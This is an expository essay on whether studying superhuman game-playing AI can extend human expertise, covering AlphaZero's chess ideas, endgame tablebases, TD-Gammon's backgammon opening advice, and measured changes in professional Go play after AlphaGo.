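# Learning from AI systems: novel chess moves and whether studying trained models can extend human expertise

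## What it means to learn from a model

Some computer programs play games, read medical images or predict measurements better than any person can. The best of them acquired this skill in training, from examples or practice, without anyone writing out the rules that make them good at it. In learning from AI systems, a person studies such a program and tries to come away knowing more about its subject, such as chess, knots or the human eye. Chess is a convenient place to start because players have recorded what they know for centuries and a player's strength is easy to measure.

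*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example position in which White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened Black king. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook (Rxh5) and continue towards checkmate. AlphaZero, a chess program from the company DeepMind, instead plays Qc1, which moves the queen back to White's first row and eases the pressure on the king. The plan is to bring the other pieces after the queen to the queenside, the left half of the board. This is slow and gives Black a chance to prepare, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

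*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, gives the reasons in more detail. White's pieces look active but have no way through Black's defences. The queen can do more on c4, supported by a rook on e1, a bishop on a4 and a pawn advance to e5. A grandmaster who analysed the position for a fixed time missed all this and chose Rxh5, judging it the only way for White to equalise.

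At the least, the grandmaster could learn from Qc1 that it is the best move in this position, but that is of little use because the position will probably never come up again. A more useful lesson would be to switch wings when an attack has stalled. Stated that simply, though, the lesson is old. Schut and colleagues describe the underlying idea as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and they warn that any such label oversimplifies it. Perhaps the grandmaster lacked a sense of *when* to switch. Or perhaps there is no wider lesson, and Qc1 works only because of a tangle of variations that only a computer can check.

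### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Choosing between these readings requires knowing roughly how the program works. Its core is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training changes these weights gradually to improve the network's outputs. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games, and it improved by playing against itself, a method called self-play.

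The network takes in a position and produces two outputs. The policy assigns each legal move a probability, which gives a list of candidate moves. The value estimates the chance that the player whose turn it is will win. The network computes these outputs by passing the position through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers, called activations. The list has 16,384 entries in one late layer of AlphaZero. Anything the network has learned about king safety or well-placed rooks must be somewhere in those numbers, though nobody labelled them.

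AlphaZero looks ahead using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search before it chooses a move, rather than simply playing the move that the policy ranks highest. The search starts from the moves that the policy favours, follows them to the opponent's likely replies and beyond, and uses the value output to assess the positions that arise. It visits promising branches more often. Schut and colleagues compare this to how a strong human player notes the important features of a position, picks a couple of candidate moves and calculates where each one leads. "Model" is the usual word for a trained network, together with its search if it has one. An "engine" is any program that plays or evaluates a board game, with or without a neural network.

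Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected scores. If player A has rating *R*ₐ and player B has rating *R*ᵦ, A's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)), counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.76. Elo is a good measure of how well someone plays but a poor guide to why, because a player who has memorised an engine's opening moves may gain points without understanding anything new.

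### What people know and what the machine knows

Schut and colleagues describe the problem using two sets. H is people's concepts and knowledge, and the capabilities these make possible. M is the equivalent for the machine. "Knowledge" is a loose word for a program, so it is safest to read M as whatever the model represents internally and uses to choose its moves. The overlap, M∩H, contains the familiar chess ideas that researchers have found in AlphaZero's network. M−H, the part of M outside H, is machine-unique knowledge, and people hoping to learn something new have to look there.

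Humans also have knowledge that the machine lacks (H−M). In one example from the preprint, AlphaZero, playing Black in a drawn endgame, forced an immediate draw with a pawn push. One of the study's grandmasters called this the worst of the drawing moves in practice, because Black could have played on without risk and waited for a human opponent to make a mistake. AlphaZero was trained on the assumption that its opponent was as strong as itself, so one drawing move was as good as another.

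The sets are a useful picture, but H is not sharply defined. It could mean what one grandmaster knows, what all grandmasters know, or everything in the chess literature. Schut and colleagues also count new connections between old concepts as part of M−H, so an idea may qualify even if all its parts are familiar. H also changes over time. *Machine intelligibility and the duality principle* (Muggleton and Michie, 1996) had earlier defined a machine as intelligible to a user when the concepts they exchange match a subset of the user's own, and it described both collections of concepts as growing. On this view, teaching enlarges H to include something that only the machine had before.

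Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. It is knowledge because it helps with some task, and a unit because it includes nothing irrelevant. In their example, someone who grasps the concept of a beak can use it to pick out birds. They test for a concept by teaching it to another agent and checking whether that agent then does better at a task.

A machine's strength can come from things other than concepts. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman strength: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. Early chess engines relied on computing power. Their programmers supplied human ideas about what makes a position good, and the engines examined far more variations than a person could.

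A person cannot acquire a machine's computing power by studying its moves, as another position in the preprint illustrates. AlphaZero plays its queen to a1, far from its own king, which is sound only if Black's coming attack fails in every variation. The grandmaster did not choose the move and, on seeing the solution, admitted worrying about Black's threats, to which AlphaZero's search had found a tactical answer. A player who took from this a general rule to move the queen to the corner would lose games. New reasoning and new knowledge, however, can be applied to other positions with an ordinary human amount of calculation. Schut and colleagues therefore exclude computing power and call the other two, together, superhuman knowledge.

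The division is not entirely clean because, as Schut and colleagues point out, computation may turn up an idea that people can use once they have seen it. Some chess plans may be like proofs that take years to find but only an afternoon to follow, and Qc1 could be one of them. Schut and colleagues speculate that human players, with their pieces already massed on one side, are primed to carry on there, while AlphaZero changes plans more freely. If so, the difference is one of reasoning and could be taught.

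### Outputs, internals, and the model as a pointer

Most people who have learned from chess engines have studied their outputs. They enter a position, read the evaluation and the best line, and try to work out the reason. Others have searched AlphaZero's games for habits, such as its readiness to advance pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues object that this still views machine knowledge (M) "through the lens of" human knowledge (H). People reading the games notice only the patterns they already have concepts for.

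I would be wrong to treat the objection as fatal to outputs, since a move can be startling without fitting any known concept.

 

Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators. They saw only the move itself, and recognizing that a move is strange is not the same as knowing what idea it is an instance of.

Learning from internals means studying a model's activations or weights. A researcher looks for a pattern in the activations that recurs across many positions, and does not need a name for it beforehand. Schut and colleagues found the Qc1 example this way, by searching AlphaZero's network for ideas that human games seem to lack. They used the internals to choose what to teach, but the grandmasters in their study saw only positions and AlphaZero's continuations.

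Researchers can also use a model to decide what to study, by finding which features of the input a prediction depends on and then investigating those features in the subject itself. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe an example from fluid mechanics. A method for scoring the influence of each input identified the most important structures in a turbulent flow, and engineers used these to guide a system that controls the flow. They also warn that explanations of this kind can be illusory, and that a plausible story told after the fact can give a false sense of understanding. The remedy is a check that does not depend on the model, such as a proof or a new experiment. Once a finding has passed such a check, it no longer depends on the model. Chess lessons are seldom independent in this way. In the grandmaster study, for example, the "correct" answer to a puzzle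 was the move AlphaZero chose.

### Michie's criterion

The idea that a machine should teach what it has learned is much older than AlphaZero. In *Machine Learning in the Next Five Years* (1988), Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, distinguished weak, strong and ultra-strong machine learning. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines the three terms. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner must also state its hypotheses in symbolic form, such as written rules. An ultra-strong learner must also teach the hypothesis to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the training data.

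That last comparison makes the criterion demanding. People improve with practice, so a rise in someone's score after a lesson does not show that the lesson caused it. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, write the effect as a difference between two similar groups:

*E*ₑₓ = *τ*ₑₓ − *τ*ₕ

Here *τ*ₕ is the average score, on new problems, of people who studied examples by themselves, and *τ*ₑₓ is the average score of people who studied the machine's explanation. If the self-taught group gets 60% right and the taught group 70%, the effect is ten percentage points, however badly both groups did at the start. A machine can be called ultra-strong only if this difference is positive and a suitable statistical test supports it. But *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that a machine's explanation can leave learners worse off than no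 explanation.

As *Learning to Play* (2026) observes, AlphaGo and most of modern machine learning are weak learners by these standards. AlphaGo improved with training but explained nothing. AlphaZero is also a weak learner, and under a literal reading of the 1988 wording it would remain one however much people learned from it, because ultra-strong learning also requires symbolic hypotheses and a list of activations is not one. Ai and colleagues drop that requirement and allow explanations in any format. This seems the right way to apply the criterion to neural networks, provided one remembers that, with AlphaZero, researchers extracted the ideas and designed the lessons.

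Michie's own work of the time gives some support to the looser reading. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) wanted machines to tutor human experts in domains too complex for people to master unaided, and they used chess endgames as their testing ground. They noted that experts cannot put most of a complex skill into words, and that a master teaches an apprentice mainly through a well-ordered series of examples. A set of chess positions that share one idea is a lesson of this kind.

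Michie's demand has recently regained support. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) applies it to science and says an explanation should enable scientists to make predictions, design experiments or solve problems that they could not before. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) argues that researchers who study the internals of neural networks should judge their findings by what people can do with them. It cites the AlphaZero study as one that proposed a specific use and tested it.

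### Four questions

Performance is not all that matters, however, because people can get better at imitating a model that is wrong, or can learn from it something that was already in the textbooks. There are therefore four questions to ask about any claim that people have learned from a model.

King points out that an idea is not novel merely because the person assessing it has never met it, and asks for a search of earlier work. He allows that a new combination of known facts can count as novel. So although the advice to switch wings is old, the idea behind Qc1 could still be new if strong players had not already learned to switch in positions like this one.

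One test of a claim learned from a model is whether it is true of the domain. For King, only nature or formal proof can finally settle this, and the approval of another AI model is not enough. Chess has such proof only for positions with few pieces, which computers have solved completely. For other positions, the best available evidence is usually more engine analysis, which is reliable in most cases but subject to any errors that engines have in common.

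To test whether people have learned an idea from a model, researchers can give them unseen problems where the idea applies. A grandmaster who has seen Qc1 can repeat it from memory. Applying the same idea in a different position, with different pieces and no hint that it applies, would show understanding.

People might have got the same insight without the model, from the raw data, from a simpler statistical method, or just by thinking for longer. The grandmaster who preferred Rxh5 had a time limit, and we can't tell from one missed move whether another hour would have been enough to find Qc1.

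## Two early cases: solved chess endgames and a backgammon network

When only a few chess pieces are left, a computer can work out the result of every possible position and store it in a table, called an endgame database or tablebase. Unlike a trained model's evaluations, these results are facts about chess. The only doubt left is whether a person could use the database's ideas elsewhere, which in the case of Qc1 was hard to separate from doubts about the machine.

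TD-Gammon, a neural network from the early 1990s that played backgammon, contrasts with the solved chess endgames. It made mistakes, but experts who saw its choices changed how they played.

### Working backwards from checkmate

In the endgame of White's king and queen against Black's king and rook, for example, the program lists every legal arrangement of the four pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. It gives depth 0 to the positions where White has just given checkmate or safely captured the rook, after which the win is simple. Any position where White can move into one of these has depth 1. The program then marks as won any position where every legal Black move leads to a position already marked as won for White. It repeats these two steps until a pass adds no new positions. White cannot force a win from the positions that remain.

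Depth *d* is the number of moves White still needs if both sides play perfectly:

White to move: *d*(*p*) = 1 + min *d*(*q*)

Black to move: *d*(*q*) = max *d*(*p*)

The minimum is over the positions White can move to, because White wants the quickest win, and the maximum is over the positions Black can move to. To play perfectly, a program looks up the depth after each legal move and picks the move with the lowest depth as White or the highest as Black. The program needs no plan, and the table contains no explanation for the move beyond the number.

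Programming errors can still make such a database wrong. The only way Michie and Hayes-Michie knew to validate one was to build another from scratch and compare the two. Tablebases, which the English grandmaster Jon Speelman calls silicon-based oracles, now cover every ending with seven pieces or fewer.

### Browne against the database

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, built the queen-versus-rook database in the 1970s. Strong players thought the ending was easy to win. ChessBase's *How God plays chess* describes top players saying so at a tournament in New Jersey, then failing repeatedly against the computer's defence. The best-documented attempts are two games by Walter Browne, an American grandmaster. *Mark Rubery Chess* dates them to 1978, but Jansen (1992), who had information from Thompson, gives 1977 in *Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search*.

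Browne had the queen, in a position where a perfect player needs 31 moves to win, the most for this endgame. Thompson allowed him 50, following the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so Browne could waste 19 moves and still win. In the first game he had wasted 20 by move 33, and he gave up at move 45. He prepared intensively for a week and tried again from virtually the same position, rotated on the board. This time he wasted exactly 19 moves and won on move 50.

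Two games are too few to show whether Browne's improvement came from a week's learning, and Jansen, who checked every move against the database, was not sure that it did. Browne's average loss fell from 0.51 to 0.38 moves per move played. But the two games were similar for about 30 moves, and Browne then reached a repeating pattern that led straight to the win. Jansen thought Browne might have been slightly lucky to reach it.

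The database did explain why players had thought the ending easy. Jansen examined 24 games between masters that reached it, all won by the side with the queen. The players with the queen went wrong on about a third of their moves, and their errors lengthened the win by an average of 0.72 moves for every move they played. At that rate they would take roughly four times as long as necessary against a perfect defender. But their opponents' errors shortened it by an average of 0.83 moves per move. The two sets of errors roughly cancelled out, and the games ended slightly sooner than they would have with perfect play on both sides. Masters knew how the ending usually goes between people, but this led them to underestimate how hard it is.

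Endgame books had a similar gap. Their analysis was mostly correct for positions fewer than 10 moves from the win, but in the deeper lines each side's moves fell short of perfect play by an average of about half a move.

Jansen also used the database to test the rules of thumb that people follow. He called a rule useful in a position if a move that obeys it is more likely to be optimal than a move picked at random. Giving check, a favourite of human players, is useful in 58% of the positions where a check is possible. It is usually useful when the win is close or very far off, but not when the win is about 10 to 28 moves away. Attacking the rook is useful less often, in about a third of positions more than 10 moves from the win and in far fewer of those closer to it. Jansen attributes these habits to playing against other people, who overlook threats.

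One rule, putting Black in zugzwang (a position where having to move is a disadvantage), did extremely well. But Jansen's test for zugzwang relied on the exact depths in the database, so a person at the board could not apply it. Using the database to identify bad human rules was much easier than using it to find good replacements.

### Two bishops against a knight

The database corrected players' sense of how difficult the queen-versus-rook ending was, and it overturned the accepted result in the ending of two bishops against a knight. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in 1851 in which Black's king and knight appeared to hold out indefinitely against White's king and two bishops. For more than a century, authorities accepted that White could not win if Black reached this kind of fortress. John Roycroft, an English endgame scholar, showed in 1972 that White could force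 Black out of the corner, but he could not tell whether Black could then build the same fortress in another corner.

Thompson later asked Roycroft which five-piece ending to compute, and Roycroft chose this one. *A Prophecy Fulfilled* reported the result in 1983 in EG, the endgame magazine that Roycroft edited. The bishops win, apart from some exceptional short draws, but the win can take as many as 66 moves. This was a new fact about chess, and later opinion could not reverse it.

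To learn how the bishops win, Roycroft compared ten printed lines of best play and divided them into five phases. White first spends 11 or 12 moves freeing a badly placed bishop, then another 14 or 15 chasing Black, who takes refuge in the old fortress. In the third phase, White forces Black out. The fourth takes about 23 moves, and according to EG it appears in no book and is sometimes excruciatingly slow and mysterious. Black keeps trying to rebuild the fortress but ends up with the king at the edge of the board. White wins the knight in the fifth phase, which covers the last dozen moves.

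This outline counts as compression because it gives a player intermediate goals, but it helps least in the fourth phase, where the player most needs guidance.

Michie saw a chance to test how far an expert could get in mastering the ending. Roycroft studied it with access to the database, and the researchers then tested his play. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he could not master the whole ending but did master it at least partially. The researchers then turned to two bishops against a queen, which they thought was even harder. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of its longest winning lines and asked each to divide it into phases, much as Roycroft had done. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public.

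Partial mastery may be enough in a real game. At the Linares tournament in 1992, Jan Timman and Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to two bishops against a knight. *A Database as a Second* recounts that Timman prepared from published computer analysis and won. It says that databases had otherwise had little effect on grandmaster play. Timman's win shows that a strong player could use the analysis after studying it for a known position, but it is weaker evidence that he could have found the moves without that preparation.

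### Which endings yield rules

Some endings are harder to reduce to a method than others. Mednis (1991), an American grandmaster, had Thompson's machine analyse a queen against a rook and knight, and a queen against a rook and bishop. He found easily understood methods in the winning positions of the first ending. In the second, the wins needed "awkward or even bizarre" sequences, and he could not turn the results directly into a method. The expert and the machine were the same in both cases, so the difference probably came from the endings themselves.

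The hardest of these endgames may be beyond human understanding. Thompson later found a 262-move win with rook and knight against two knights. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through it and thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

John Nunn, an English grandmaster and mathematician, made the most sustained attempt to turn the databases into lessons. He published *Secrets of Rook Endings*, *Secrets of Pawnless Endings* and *Secrets of Minor-Piece Endings* between 1992 and 1995. The first covers a single ending, rook and pawn against rook, in more than 300 pages.

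Nunn gave the usual annotation marks exact meanings. An exclamation mark means that the move is the only one that keeps the result, and a question mark means that the move worsens the result. A reader can then see where only one move works and where several do, which is hard to see from a line of best play.

He also looked for formations that a player could remember. In queen against rook, for example, he described a "third-rank defence", in which Black's rook holds White's king back along the third row from the edge. Rubery notes that this is useful to the defender in practice. A player can aim for a named formation without knowing the depth of any position.

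The database gave the correct result for each position in these books, and Nunn decided which positions to compare and what to call the patterns. He could also check each proposed rule against every position it covered and list the exceptions, which earlier writers had no way to do.

### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, each player races fifteen checkers around a board of 24 points, moving by the roll of two dice. A player with two or more checkers on a point stops the opponent from landing there. A lone checker, called a blot, is sent back to the start if the opponent lands on it. The dice produce so many possible continuations that nobody can work backwards through the full game the way Thompson did with chess endings, so players rely heavily on judgment.

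Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network to supply that judgment. It took a position as input and estimated each side's chances of winning, including the chance of a gammon, a win that counts double. The program evaluated the position after each legal play and chose the play that led to the best one. The network began with random weights and improved by playing against itself, as AlphaZero later did.

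After each move the program compared its new estimate with the previous one. If *V* is the estimate for one position and *V*′ the estimate for the next, the simplest form of the update to the weights *w* is:

Δ*w* = *α*(*V*′ − *V*)∇*V*

Here ∇*V* is how the estimate responds to each weight, and *α* sets the size of the step. If the network gives White a 55% chance of winning and then, a move later, 65%, the update raises the first estimate slightly. At the end of a game the actual result replaces *V*′, so wins and losses gradually correct the estimates for all the earlier positions. Tesauro's method, temporal-difference learning, also applies each correction to earlier positions, by a smaller amount the further back they are.

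Tesauro's first experiments gave the network only the raw board position, but the stronger versions also received features that human experts considered important. Version 2.1 of the program trained on about 1.5 million games, then played 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, and finished one point behind. Kit Woolsey, another leading player, thought its positional judgment was far better than his own, though he thought he was still better in some technical areas.

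### Slotting or splitting

The best-known change in human play was in the opening, including how to play a first roll of 4-1. Players number the points from their own side of the board. Most used the 4 to move a checker from the 13-point to the 9-point, but they disagreed about how to play the 1.

The traditional choice was to slot, moving a checker from the 6-point to the 5-point. The 5-point is one of the most valuable on the board, and a player who covers that checker with a second one on the next turn will hold it. But 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit the checker immediately: the eleven containing a 4, the two ways to roll 3-1, and the doubles 1-1 and 2-2. A hit sets the player back 20 steps in the race. For years most experts thought the point was worth this risk.

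TD-Gammon rated the slot below the split, which moves one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24-point to the 23-point. The split leaves the 5-point for later, but it gives the back checkers more ways to establish themselves on a better point and avoids the slot's immediate risk of being hit by 15 rolls. Leading players had long known both moves, so only the comparison between them was new. Over the following years, tournament players largely gave up the slot with this roll.

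They also had evidence from rollouts, which was better than the network's estimate. In a rollout, a program starts from the position after one candidate play and finishes the game thousands of times with random dice, choosing the moves for both sides. It does the same for the other play and compares the average scores. The rollouts also favoured the split.

The difference is only a few hundredths of a point per game, which is why players had not noticed it from experience. If single results have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the standard error of an average over *n* games is 1.2/√*n*. That is 0.12 for 100 games, which is too large to detect the difference, and 0.012 for 10,000. Backgammon players had long done rollouts by hand, but 10,000 games were too many to play out that way for one opening move.

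A rollout is a partly independent check on the network's estimate, because the rules of backgammon decide who wins each simulated game. But the network still chooses the moves, so the comparison will be biased if it plays the positions after a slot worse than those after a split. Many errors affect both plays equally and cancel out, and later, stronger programs also ranked the split higher with 4-1. This is good evidence that the split is better, though it is less certain than a result from a solved endgame.

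### Why the backgammon lesson was easier to adopt

The backgammon lesson was small but often useful. A 4-1 comes up in one opening in fifteen, always in the same position, and a player needs to remember only one move. Browne had to make dozens of consecutive decisions in positions he would probably never see again, against a defence that exploited every inaccuracy.

The form of the answers also mattered. Depth measures how long a win will take, but not how easy the position is for a person to handle. TD-Gammon's estimates were in points per game, the unit players already used to weigh risks, and experts could explain the split afterwards in terms of blots, good points and safety.

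It is less clear how far the lesson applied beyond the memorised move. Players face the same choice between slotting and splitting with an opening 2-1, and there the two plays came out almost equal in later rollouts. The 4-1 result was correct, but a player who concluded from it that slotting is always wrong would have been mistaken.

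## How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

TD-Gammon changed how backgammon experts played a few opening rolls. Go professionals were routinely studying with superhuman engines within a few years of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Go players have recorded their games for centuries, so researchers can compare professional play before and after this change.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black going first. Stones don't move once placed. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty intersections next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. The goal is to surround more territory than the opponent, and White gets a few bonus points, called komi, to make up for going second.

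Go games usually begin in the corners, where territory is easiest to make because the edges of the board already close off two sides. Players often follow standard corner sequences called joseki, which have been refined until neither side comes out ahead. In a typical joseki, one player gets secure territory in the corner and the other gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. The wall surrounds nothing yet, but it will help its owner in later fights, an advantage called influence. Players can count territory but have to judge how much influence is worth, and AlphaGo's moves often implied a different value from the one professionals were used to.

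### Move 37

Lee Sedol and other experts expected him to win all five games against AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016, according to *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023). He lost the match 4–1. AlphaGo played Black in the second game, and its move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone on the side facing the centre.

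The usual answer to a shoulder hit is to extend along the edge underneath it, which gives the defender territory and the attacker influence. Professionals normally played shoulder hits against stones on the third line from the edge, where the defender gets only two rows of territory. AlphaGo played one against a stone on the fourth line, so its stone stood on the fifth and White, the defender, could expect three rows. By the standards of the time, this was too much territory to give up for influence.

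AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues, 2022). The estimate was reasonable because DeepMind had trained this version partly on human games. AlphaGo played the move anyway because of its search.

The stone limited what White could build on the right side and gave Black strength towards the centre, where it supported Black's stones in other parts of the board. AlphaGo won the game, but it is hard to say how much move 37 contributed. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed the game with KataGo, a later open-source engine, in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was about 40% at the start, because of the komi, and rose most sharply at move 50.

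This doesn't mean that move 37 was weak. An engine's estimate is already based on the next move being good, so even a brilliant move should barely change it. Large jumps usually follow an opponent's mistake. But the curve doesn't support the idea that move 37 decided the game.

The move is also hard to learn from, because whether a fifth-line shoulder hit works depends on stones all over the board, much as Qc1 depended on the whole chess position. Professionals found it easier to adopt ideas about the corners, which come up in every game.

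### The early 3-3 invasion

Players often claim a corner by placing a stone on its 4-4 point, where the fourth lines from the two edges cross. This leaves room for the opponent to invade at the 3-3 point, one step diagonally closer to the corner. The invader usually secures a small territory while the other player builds a wall around it.

Professionals had known this invasion for generations, but the standard advice was to wait. On a nearly empty board the wall faces open space on both sides, and its influence seemed worth far more than a small corner. Later in the game, other stones would reduce its value. Versions of AlphaGo after the Lee match often invaded in the opening anyway, as did later open engines. They also tended to skip the traditional follow-up exchange on the second line, which helped the opponent make the wall solid. Without that exchange, the wall kept some weaknesses that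 the invader could exploit later.

As with the split in backgammon, the move was old and only its assessment was new. But the lesson is broader than the one about a 4-1 roll, because if a wall on an empty board is worth less than players thought, that should affect their choices in many other positions. A professional who invades early may understand this or may just be following the engine's sequence, and the two look the same in a game record.

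### Better moves from 2017

In 2016 professionals could study AlphaGo's games but could not use it to analyze their own, because DeepMind had published an article about AlphaGo but had not released the program. After an update in February 2017, Leela became the first publicly available engine stronger than the best humans. Leela Zero followed a few months later, and the South Korean national team trained with it. With these engines, professionals could check their own games and ideas.

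Choi and colleagues compared games from before and after February 2017. They used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games played from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves by 1,241 players. Each player's score for a game was the average, over that player's 15 moves, of

(chance of winning after the move played) − (chance of winning after the engine's best move).

A score of zero means the player lost nothing compared with the engine. Before the release, players lost an average of 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterwards they lost 0.756 points less, an improvement of about 30%. The comparison adjusts for who was playing on each side, so the improvement is not just due to stronger players entering the sample. Move quality had already been rising slightly, but it rose about seventeen times as fast after the release. Players made fewer serious errors, their worst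 errors were smaller, and they played the engine's top move more often. They were not allowed to consult engines during games, so they must have relied on what they had learned or memorised beforehand.

Choi and colleagues had no records of who used the engines, so they compared age groups, expecting younger players to use them more. Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. This helps rule out causes that would affect everyone equally, such as a change in tournament conditions. The two groups had been at similar, stable levels before the release, which makes it less likely that young players were improving faster for other reasons.

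A much longer record makes it less likely that the change in 2017 merely continued an old trend. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking up to 60 moves from the start of each game. Its Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance lost by playing the player's move instead of the engine's. If the engine's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gives 49%, the index is 97. The index changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

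The researchers also measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence never seen in earlier games and subtracting that move's number from 60. If the tenth move was the first to make the sequence new, the game scored 50. Scores tend to fall over time, because the more games there are on record, the longer a new game is likely to follow one of them. After 2016 scores rose, which means players were departing from previously played sequences earlier.

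Shin and colleagues then compared the quality of these novel moves with that of all other moves. The table shows the differences implied by their estimates, in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves played before superhuman AI.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before 2016, a move that departed from known sequences was on average 0.61 points worse than an ordinary move. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.1 points. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI encouraged players to explore, which improved their decisions. The figures fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that players improved for some other reason and their new moves improved along with the rest.

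### Players without engines

Comparing players who had access to engines with players who did not gives better evidence that the engines caused the improvement. South Korea's compulsory military service made this comparison possible. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study by Minkyu Shin and colleagues of Go players who could not use the new open-source engines while in the army. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

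This comparison is useful because these players were cut off from engines by the army's rules, not by a lack of interest. But soldiers also have less time to practise and fewer strong opponents, so a player might have stagnated in the army even with an engine. The group was also probably small, since few professionals are in uniform at any one time, and in a small group a real improvement can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Still, the result agrees with the timing in 2017 and with the age difference, and together they make a good case that engines caused much of the improvement.

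### Memorised or understood

All of this could have happened without anyone understanding Go better, because players who memorised engine sequences would make stronger moves, some of them new to human play. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

They first removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total. The remaining moves improved by a similar amount. This rules out only the most direct copying, because a player might have memorised the engine's second choice or another program's first choice.

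By move 21, the sequence of moves is new in 99% of games, so players can't have memorised the best reply to that exact position. The quality of play still improved in moves 21 to 50, as well as in the first 20.

However, two players could reach a position nobody had ever seen while still playing corner moves they had memorized. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. Four of these patterns would take 32 moves, and players know many that are longer. Moves 21 to 30 are therefore weak evidence of understanding, and moves 41 to 50 are somewhat better evidence.

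Having more time to think could also explain improvement at that stage. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later parts of the game, which they cannot prepare. A player who has memorised the opening can think longer about move 45, and will probably play it better even without understanding the game more deeply.

Shin and colleagues also examined players' replies immediately after an opponent first departed from the engine's preferred moves, and found that these improved too. This is a useful test because a player who had memorised only the main line would have to work out the reply themselves. But anyone who studies with an engine is likely to look up the common departures too.

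To test whether the rise in novelty came from players copying AI moves, researchers added 600,000 moves from an engine's games against itself, dated as if they came just before the arrival of superhuman AI. Any human sequence that repeated one of these would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed. But if each game contributed 60 moves, this would be only about 10,000 games, a small sample of what players could have seen on their screens.

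Memory seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because the improvement appears in so many different subsets of moves. But no one has measured how much would remain after accounting for familiar corner positions and extra thinking time, and game records may not be enough to settle the question. A more direct test would give professionals unfamiliar middlegame positions and a fixed amount of time, before and after a period of study with an engine.

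The evidence also covers only the first 60 moves, little more than a quarter of a typical game. Cerioli and colleagues analysed a sample of professional games since 2016, which lasted about 219 moves on average. They found that human error rates still climb steadily through the late middlegame, as unresolved fights accumulate.

### An engine as the judge

Both studies measured move quality with an engine of the same kind as those the players had been studying. Leela Zero was itself one of the programs the players used. If the engine misevaluates some type of position and a player copies its mistake, the player's score goes up. Match results can't correct for this, because every win for one professional is a loss for another, so the average result would stay at 50% even if everyone became much stronger.

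There is good reason to trust the engines' judgment in general. Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would score about six points in 10,000 games against it. AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from matches between programs, because a human would lose almost every game, but the gap is too large for the engines to be badly wrong about what wins.

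Brinkmann and colleagues cite a replay of human matches from the last 300 years, in which an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero agreed with the players more often in more recent games. Players before 2016 couldn't have been copying it, so they were moving towards the same choices through their own experience. This suggests that agreement with the engine reflects skill at Go. Agreement then rose steeply after 2017, when copying became possible.

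Choi and colleagues also report that better move quality led to more wins. This checks the engine's judgement of moves against actual results, although it mostly confirms that the engine can recognise large mistakes. The average improvement was less than one percentage point per move, small enough that an error shared by several engines could matter. Go engines have blind spots, including some that a human can exploit.

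### More novelty and less variety

Professionals now leave the recorded sequences earlier, but their corner play has become more alike. Choi and colleagues counted standard patterns in the first corner where players fought in each of 52,507 professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before 2017, each year's four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total. Afterwards, the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. The pattern that became the most popular had almost never appeared before, and it soon reached 18.7%.

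They also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration. The index is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns, so it equals 1/*n* when *n* patterns are equally common. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally common patterns to 20.

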